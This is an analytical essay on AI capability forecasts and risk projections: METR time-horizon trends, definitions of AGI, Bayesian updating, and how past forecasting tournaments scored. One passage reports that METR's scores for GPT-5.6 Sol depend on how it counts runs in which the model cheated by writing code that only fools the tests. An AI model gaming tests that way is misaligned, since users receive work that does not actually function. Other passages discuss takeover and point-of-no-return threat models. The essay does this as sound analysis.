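# How to treat disagreement about AI capability forecasts and risk projections

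## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Capability forecasts are estimates of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when. Risk projections are estimates of the harm that could follow. People who know the field well disagree widely about both. In 2026, some expected AI to take over AI research within about a year, while others did not expect AI to outdo skilled professionals until the middle of the century. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

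Each camp thinks the other is making an avoidable mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says that anyone who sees no real chance of superintelligence (AI that does nearly everything better than people) in 2027 is making "a clear mistake". Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that AI systems are far less capable than the best-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

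### What each group expects

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) brought their forecasts forward. They now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will likely arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. An SAR is, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI help. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

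In late October 2026, Metaculus, an online platform that pools its users' forecasts, gave 8 November 2030 as the central date for the "first general AI system", with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Such a system is a different kind of machine from SAR. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, reproduces the criteria: a single unified system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to expose it as a machine. The full criteria also include general robotic ability, which an AI researcher could do without. For a "weakly general" system, which has to meet a lower bar, Metaculus users gave September 2027. A reader who asks only when "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) will come could therefore find two answers about three years apart on the same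 website on the same day.

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which describes a survey from April and May 2026. The institute asked its panelists when most of them would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record on earlier questions) gave 2047.

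Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent in each group thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and about 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% sometime in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but they show that "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates what the panel said.

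Definitions clearly account for some of the spread. A person could expect an SAR in 2027 and the institute's AGI much later, because automating AI research does not by itself automate law or accountancy. But Lifland and colleagues also forecast a broader milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. TED-AI requires more skill than the institute's AGI, yet they think it may well arrive more than a decade before the year to which the expert panel gives a probability of about 20%. Adjusting the definitions would not close that gap. The dates of the forecasts might explain a little of it, since the panel answered about half a year before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

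A forecast with no definition at all is harder to classify. The last prediction for the coming year in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, reads, in full, "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), objects that nobody will be able to say in a year whether it came true.

### Observation, forecast, projection and scenario

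An **observation** is a result that someone has already measured. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. One can accept that number and still dispute what it means. Naam argues that machine-graded tests favour tidy tasks, so a good score overstates how well a model handles messy real work.

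A **forecast** is a statement of how likely a future event is, or of when it will happen. In the same survey the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The Mythos result came close to that with more than seven months of the year to go. (This was no isolated case, if Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is right about the preceding 18 months.)

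A **projection** is a statement of what will follow if named assumptions hold. Lifland and colleagues offer several. If the recent rate of AI progress continues in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, an SAR will probably exist by the end of 2027. If instead the productivity boost that AI developers report in their own work keeps growing exponentially, an SAR arrives in mid-2028. Neither date is the group's overall opinion. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the output of the group's models from its "all-things-considered forecasts", which include adjustments for whatever the models leave out.

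Climate science has used this distinction for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reserves "prediction" for an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually develop. It uses "projection" for an estimate that depends on assumptions that may or may not come true, such as assumptions about future emissions. If the world cuts its emissions and warms less than a high-emissions projection showed, the projection was not wrong, because the emissions it assumed did not occur. Likewise, an AI projection that assumes no deliberate slowdown is not wrong if governments impose one and AI advances more slowly than projected.

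Someone who uses a projection to argue for action has to defend its assumptions as well as its arithmetic, because a sceptic who accepts every step of the calculation may still think the trend will change. Likewise, a sceptic who calls a projection "speculation" has not yet said which assumption fails.

Some forecasts also depend on a condition. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and asked how likely each was and how fast the economy would grow under it. According to Klement, even with rapid progress, nobody except the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year. This result separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what the improvement will do, two questions that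 are usually mixed together.

A conditional forecast estimates how likely an outcome is if a condition holds, which can differ from the effect of bringing that condition about. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of elections, where people who ask how the economy will do if a party wins usually want to know what the victory would cause. The two are easy to confuse in AI. Suppose companies pause development only after something frightening has happened. Disasters might then be more common in worlds with a pause than in worlds without one, even if every pause made the world safer.

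A **scenario** is one detailed, internally consistent story about how events could go. It makes assumptions concrete, and it need not follow its writers' central estimate. *AI 2027* is the standard example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team left the story in 2027, partly because he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year and partly because changing it would have been a nuisance. The most likely year can easily come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, so Kokotajlo could publish a story set in 2027 while thinking the explosion would more likely than not come later.

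### From capability to harm

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do and when. A risk projection combines a capability forecast with claims about safeguards, the goals that the systems or their users will pursue, and how people will respond when something starts to go wrong.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* makes some of the steps explicit. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He estimates adoption separately, giving even odds that ten years or more will pass before AI actually does half of those jobs. He also estimates when we will reach a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 50% chance that this point comes within ten years of AGI, and a 25% chance that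 it takes longer than fifty. He calls the number "hand-wavey", probably rightly. It covers only what an AI could do, so the probability that any AI would want to eliminate humans has to be estimated separately.

Small disagreements over such premises multiply. Imagine two people who both think it 60% likely that AI will be capable of causing a catastrophe by 2035. The first gives a 50% chance that such systems will have dangerous goals, a 50% chance that safeguards then fail, and a 50% chance that people then fail to recover control. Her risk is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The second puts 10% on each of the three steps and arrives at 0.06%. They agree completely about capability and differ on catastrophe by a factor of 125. (The numbers are invented.)

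Real forecasts also show that expecting powerful AI early does not commit anyone to a high estimate of doom. Metaculus users expect general AI around 2030, which is early compared with the expert panel's forecast, but they give only a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI.

A contributor to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a discussion of forecasts by the forecasting group Samotsvety, objects to basing risk projections on AGI dates at all. The contributor rejects the two-part question "will we get AGI, and if so, will disaster follow?" because a system that never met the definition of AGI could still cause disaster. This seems right, since a system that was excellent at designing weapons but bad at accounting would fail the institute's test and could still kill a great many people. A risk projection must therefore be about the capability that would cause the harm,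 and a late date for AGI is less reassuring than it looks.

The harms in a forecast need defining as much as the milestones do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The magazine calls fears of disaster this soon an outlier even among people who worry about AI for a living. Christiano's statement can't be compared directly with the 1% from Metaculus, which covers only extinction and a different period. Mowshowitz records similar confusion over Eli Lifland's worry that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean extinction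 and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A **credence** is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 100%. Their credence before seeing a piece of evidence is the **prior**, and their credence after seeing it is the **posterior**. The **likelihood ratio** measures how strongly the evidence bears on the claim. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

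Bayes' rule connects them. It is easiest to use with odds, where a credence of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from the ordinary definition of conditional probability. For a claim H and evidence E, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same formula holds for the claim's negation, not-H. Divide the first by the second and P(E) cancels:

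P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Suppose you wake up and wonder whether it rained in the night. At this time of year it rains on one night in five, so your prior odds are 1 to 4. You look out and the street is wet. You would see that after 90% of rainy nights and 15% of dry ones, since street cleaners sometimes wet the street on dry nights. The likelihood ratio is 90/15, or 6, so your odds become 6 to 4, a credence of 60%. Then you notice the roofs of the parked cars are wet too. The cleaners never touch those, so you would see this after 90% of rainy nights and perhaps 3% of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is 30, so your odds rise to 45 to 1, a credence of about 98%.

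Suppose your neighbour knows that cleaners hose the street every night. For her, a wet street is as likely without rain as with it, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 20%. She has seen the same evidence as you and ignored none of it. But if she also sees wet car roofs, which the hosing is less likely to explain, and still says 20%, you might begin to wonder whether she is ignoring evidence.

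Much of the dispute over AI is about how to interpret the same evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people with late dates for human-level AI need not expect slower gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. They may expect the same gains but think that benchmarks reveal less about how near human-level AI is. A new record score would then give them little reason to change their dates. It is less clear whether researchers have found any evidence that would be likely only if human-level AI were near. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert opinion, finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts is reliable enough to rule artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon in or out. That leaves plenty of room for reasonable doubt, although what researchers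 have already observed rules out some doubts.

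## How a measurement becomes a projection

Forecasts of powerful AI within the next year or two rely heavily on one chart, METR's plot of time horizons against model release dates. People who argue about the chart usually disagree about one step in making or extending it, and they often don't say which.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The first step is to time skilled professionals on software tasks that range from a few seconds' work to more than a working day's. An attempt fails if the person gives up, submits a wrong answer or runs out of time after eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

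AI models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit, so a model with a time horizon of two hours may have finished in minutes rather than two hours.

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, p is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, since a task of length h gives p = 1/(1 + 1). Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The same model therefore has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

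The last step before forecasting is to plot the logarithm of h against release date and fit a straight line. METR uses the logarithm because horizons have grown exponentially. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is 180-fold, or 7.5 doublings in 35 months, which is one doubling every 4.7 months. METR's fit estimates the doubling time from all the leading models it has measured instead of two.

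Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, which now matter most. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Counting only successful attempts may also distort the task lengths, because perhaps only the quickest people finish a very hard task.

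In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus rejects the idea of using human time to measure difficulty. He has a point. Natalia Coelho observed in 2025 that leading models failed at some tasks that took people less than ten minutes but excelled at others that took hours or days. Human time can still summarize results on METR's tasks, as long as models succeed less often on the longer ones. It is a much weaker basis for predicting how a model will do on a different kind of task that takes people equally long.

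### Extending the line

Suppose someone wants to know when a model will reach a horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours, at a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, so the horizon has to grow 167/12 = 13.9 times, which is log₂(13.9) = 3.8 doublings.

How long that takes depends on which past period we extrapolate from. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The 12-hour starting point is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The table shows when the trend line reaches a work-month for each combination of doubling time and starting point.

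| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 (747 days) | October 2028 | October 2026 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | June 2027 (497 days) | November 2027 | July 2026 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | January 2027 (337 days) | April 2027 | June 2026 |

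In this example, changing only how far back the data goes moves the projected date by more than a year. A long window uses more data but averages over periods in which companies built models differently. A short window follows the current pace but relies on a handful of models. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

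These doubling times predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, enough to move a projected date by one or two months.

METR published a larger revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. I applied the same arithmetic to these second-hand figures. Starting from Opus 4.6, horizons reach a work-month after 3.8 doublings, which take just under 14 months and end in March 2027. Starting from Astra, released in September 2026, and assuming a 40-hour work week, they reach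 it in April 2027. The new figures also contradict the table's last column, which projected a work-month horizon by a date that has already passed.

So a projection of work-month tasks in 2027 is a fairly ordinary extension of the data, at least for tasks like METR's. A sceptic may still doubt the trend, but it is hard to defend the view that someone must have invented a dramatic acceleration to get there. (At a 50% success rate, of course, the model would still fail at half of those tasks.)

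### The choices inside an observation

Even the data points on the chart depend on decisions about which tasks to use. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. Together with smaller revisions to the estimates for other models, this shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks are better and that they measure a slightly different quantity.

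A set of tasks can also become too easy. METR locates a model's horizon by finding tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. As Timothy Lee explains, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so little remained to show where its ability ended. That is why the upper end of its interval is 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned about the result on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

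METR got a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than 4.6 doublings above the lowest. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference equal to over 16 months of progress.

The right way to count cheated runs depends on what one wants to know. An employer who asked for working software can't use code that only fools the tests, so for her a cheated run is a failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure could understate its ability. Any single figure for Sol depends on this choice, though people who quote one may not realize it.

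A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. A model takes it through a harness, a program that presents each situation and passes the model's moves back. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and at 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, while the other may be closer to what a customer can get out of Astra. Two people who disagree about whether Astra solved the test could therefore both be citing the foundation accurately.

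### Which curve to extend

A straight line on METR's chart means exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. Growth could also be faster than exponential. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Ten doublings then take 853 days instead of 1,310. Under this formula, the horizon doubles infinitely many times by day 1,310. Nobody should take that result literally, but it shows how much a small change in the formula can affect a projection.

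Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project have given one argument for this kind of acceleration. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because a system that can keep a project on course for 100 years presumably has most of the skills it needs to do so for 1,000. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, which would bend the trend line upward.

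Growth could instead level off. An S-shaped curve closely resembles an exponential for much of its rise. If horizons followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it would pass through 11.9 hours when the matching exponential stood at 12, and through 143 hours when the exponential stood at 167. The February 2026 measurement had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which was too wide to distinguish the two curves. The difference would be obvious by the time the exponential reached 1,000 hours and the S-curve reached 500, but that would be late for anyone who had needed a forecast.

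A flexible enough curve can pass close to all the past points and still predict badly, so closeness of fit is a poor way to choose between curves. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI's researchers instead fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, used each one to predict the later part, and measured the errors. They repeated this until the data ran out, adding one observation to the early part each time. Their main comparison used errors on predictions up to six months ahead. They also checked whether leaving out individual observations, or blocks of them, changed which curve predicted best.

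They did this for four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch's general capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. On the first three, progress had sped up since 2023. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it tests a kind of work that companies have not trained models for, or because it has too little early data to reveal one.

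Epoch's comparison gives sceptics and enthusiasts some common ground. Progress on several important tests did accelerate, and a sceptic who denies this should explain what is wrong with the comparison. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. These curves stay close together over six months but would be far apart over five years.

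None of Epoch's eight candidate curves flattens towards a ceiling (the closest is a line with a single bend, which could bend downward). The test was a good way to check whether progress had accelerated, but it can't show whether progress is about to reach a limit. One reason to expect some slowing is that part of the recent gain probably came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and developers reward its successes. Once reinforcement learning takes up much of a company's computing budget, the company can't keep multiplying it at the same rate. Some people therefore expected a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. If the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is right, that slowdown had not begun by November.

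### Modelling what nobody has measured

The timeline model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* did much more than extend a trend line. It estimated when AI would reach a very high level of coding skill, and it allowed for AI helping with AI research along the way. In 2025 a critic who writes as titotal examined the model in detail and objected that the data supported very little of it. In particular, titotal argued that the faster-than-exponential curve had an arbitrary shape and no evidence to support it. The modellers had also set aside a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and used their own judgement of when AI would reach the top of the benchmark.

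Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. He conceded that a graph the team had posted did not represent the model's typical path, and that the team had not prominently stated how much the forecast relied on non-obvious choices of inputs. He did not accept titotal's main conclusion. He said more data would be welcome, but a model limited to existing measurements would have to omit factors that obviously matter. He thought theirs was the least bad timeline model available, and that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. If someone were very sure that horizons have no built-in tendency to accelerate but accepted the other inputs, the model's probability for that date would fall considerably but stay above 10%.

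Lifland seems right that leaving a factor out is also a guess. A trend line that ignores automated research in effect assumes that automation will make no difference, and there is no data for that either. Titotal also seems right to question how much the output is worth. When FutureSearch, another forecasting group, supplied its own estimates for the same model, the median was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 for the *AI 2027* team, and most of that difference came from who chose the inputs.

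A model like this is useful for finding out what one's opinions imply and whether they fit together. Working through this one changed its makers' minds, and was a large part of the reason Kokotajlo moved his own date to 2028. So one commenter on the exchange went a bit too far in saying that if a curve is very sensitive to its inputs, and you pick the inputs that feel right, you might as well draw it by hand. But someone who already knows the forecasters' opinions should not count the model as additional evidence for those opinions, except where its inputs come from measurements.

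### From a score to a catastrophe

People who argue from benchmark scores to catastrophe claim that the scores reflect ability at real work, that ability will keep growing, that AI will then automate AI research, that automated research will produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will do great harm. Each claim needs an assumption that the earlier ones don't supply.

Treating a score as a measure of real ability assumes that the tasks resemble the job. METR's researchers have listed ways in which their tasks don't. A program can mark every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. The researchers also rated each task's messiness on a 16-point scale. As *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would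 score between 9 and 15. METR found similar trends for its tidier and messier tasks, which is reassuring for work that scores up to about 8.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides early direct evidence from real work. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from an estimated 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

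Naam bases his case against the famous charts on such data. He compares 80% horizons and finds that OpenAI's rose far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart would suggest. The choice of 80% matters a lot. If we fit METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four percentages, and treat each band of tasks as if they were all one length, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. It doubles every five months, which is slower than every 3.6 months, but not hugely so. The 80% horizon on the same curve rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is crude, and the 80% figures are less reliable because 80% is outside the range of success rates used in the fit. Still, it suggests Naam could be right about reliable performance while the METR chart is roughly right about the pace of improvement at 50% success.

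The gap in level is large either way. A work week on METR's tasks is about 18 times two and a quarter hours, or a little over four doublings. If the gap stayed that size, AI performance on real research work would trail performance on the benchmark by roughly 15 to 21 months. That delay would seriously weaken a forecast for early 2027 but barely affect an argument about whether AGI comes before 2050. A gap that keeps widening, as Naam expects, would matter much more.

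A projection of future ability also assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue, including the growth in spending, chips and training methods. The choice of curve expresses an opinion about this but can't establish it. The trend in one type of task also may not apply to another. Companies can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, so coding and mathematics may keep improving quickly while other skills improve at a different rate.

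A projection of automated research has to assume that AI can do the whole job, including the parts that are hard to grade, such as deciding which question is worth asking and noticing when a result is meaningless. METR's November update included some work of this type. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

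Cost is another obstacle. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% improvement in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly tuned record. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that human work becomes better value than AI once the budget passes a threshold between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, though newer models might do better.

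AI can speed research up before it automates all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that progress at Anthropic is already roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. The more kinds of long task AI does better than people, the more a sceptic needs to explain what is left for people to do.

**Superintelligence.** Even fully automated AI research might not keep accelerating. It does so only if each advance multiplies the speed of research by more than the work needed for the next advance grows. Suppose an improvement takes a year and doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement needs one and a half times as much work, it takes nine months, and progress accelerates. If it needs three times as much, it takes eighteen months, and progress slows. A shortage of computing power for experiments could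 also slow progress. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR telling readers that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The word "naively" matters because the inference assumes that advances will keep speeding up research enough to sustain the acceleration.

**Harm.** Cotra also expects the systems that come out of such a feedback loop to be able to develop new weapons quickly and to overpower humanity easily in a conflict. This is a claim about who would win, so someone could agree with it and still think catastrophe unlikely. As with Scott Alexander's point of no return, the chance that any conflict happens is a separate estimate, and it can't be derived from a time horizon of any length.

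## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates that we can compare the predictions of several groups of forecasters with what happened. Few of those forecasts concern the things people argue about most, such as when human-level AI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is. We therefore also have to ask how much a forecaster's record on small questions should count when we judge their forecasts on big ones.

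### Scoring one forecast

Forecasting tournaments grade their participants with the **Brier score**, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is

(forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast, a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

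The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. Domain experts gave 8.6% and scored 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

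Squaring the error has a useful effect. Suppose you believe an event has probability p and you announce f. The score you should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on what you announce, and the first is smallest when f equals p, so you can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging your opinion.

One question is still very little evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. Events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so a forecaster who says 2.3% on 43 questions and sees one of the events happen is almost perfectly calibrated. Her average score is about 0.02, but someone who saw only the question she missed could easily think she was overconfident. To find out whether the superforecasters were unlucky or overconfident, we need their other answers.

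### The 2022 tournament

The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on particular threats. When the institute reviewed their accuracy, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects that included bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

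| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress, but by well below the ratio of about 65 to 1 that we would get by multiplying the four ratios together. Multiplying them would be valid only if the results were independent, and the same advances in language models lay behind all four. A forecaster who made the single mistake of underestimating those advances would miss all four questions.

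The same tournament also produced large errors in the other direction, so general caution can't explain these misses. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

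Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of the educated public. Taken individually, though, neither beat a simple rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough for a slight and uncertain advantage over the no-change rule but not enough to beat the trend rule.

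*Long range subjective probability*, an analysis of forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from political specialists, notes that these specialists had trouble beating simple base rates when they predicted which leaders would lose office. This doesn't mean that every trend line is reliable. The simple rules did well partly because many of Tetlock's questions asked about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that, unlike AI benchmark scores, change slowly.

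The AI errors also repeat an earlier pattern. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), progress on tests such as MATH fell in the far upper tail of forecasters' predictions. Superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

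### Expert panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the 2050 date for AGI, regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. Several of the panel's near-term forecasts have so far been much too low.

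FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the institute's experts gave AI even odds of reaching 55% on the undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Todd, a member of the panel, puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. If the figures in both sources are for the same problems, AI passed the experts' 2030 figure more than three years early.

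In November and December 2025, the median expert on a forecasting panel predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, though not always the same one, and three between them. The panel's forecast was too low, but each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the size of the miss doesn't mean much.

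The Forecasting Research Institute's panel probably also forecast too low a time horizon, since METR's May result for Mythos nearly matched the median expert's forecast for the end of 2026.

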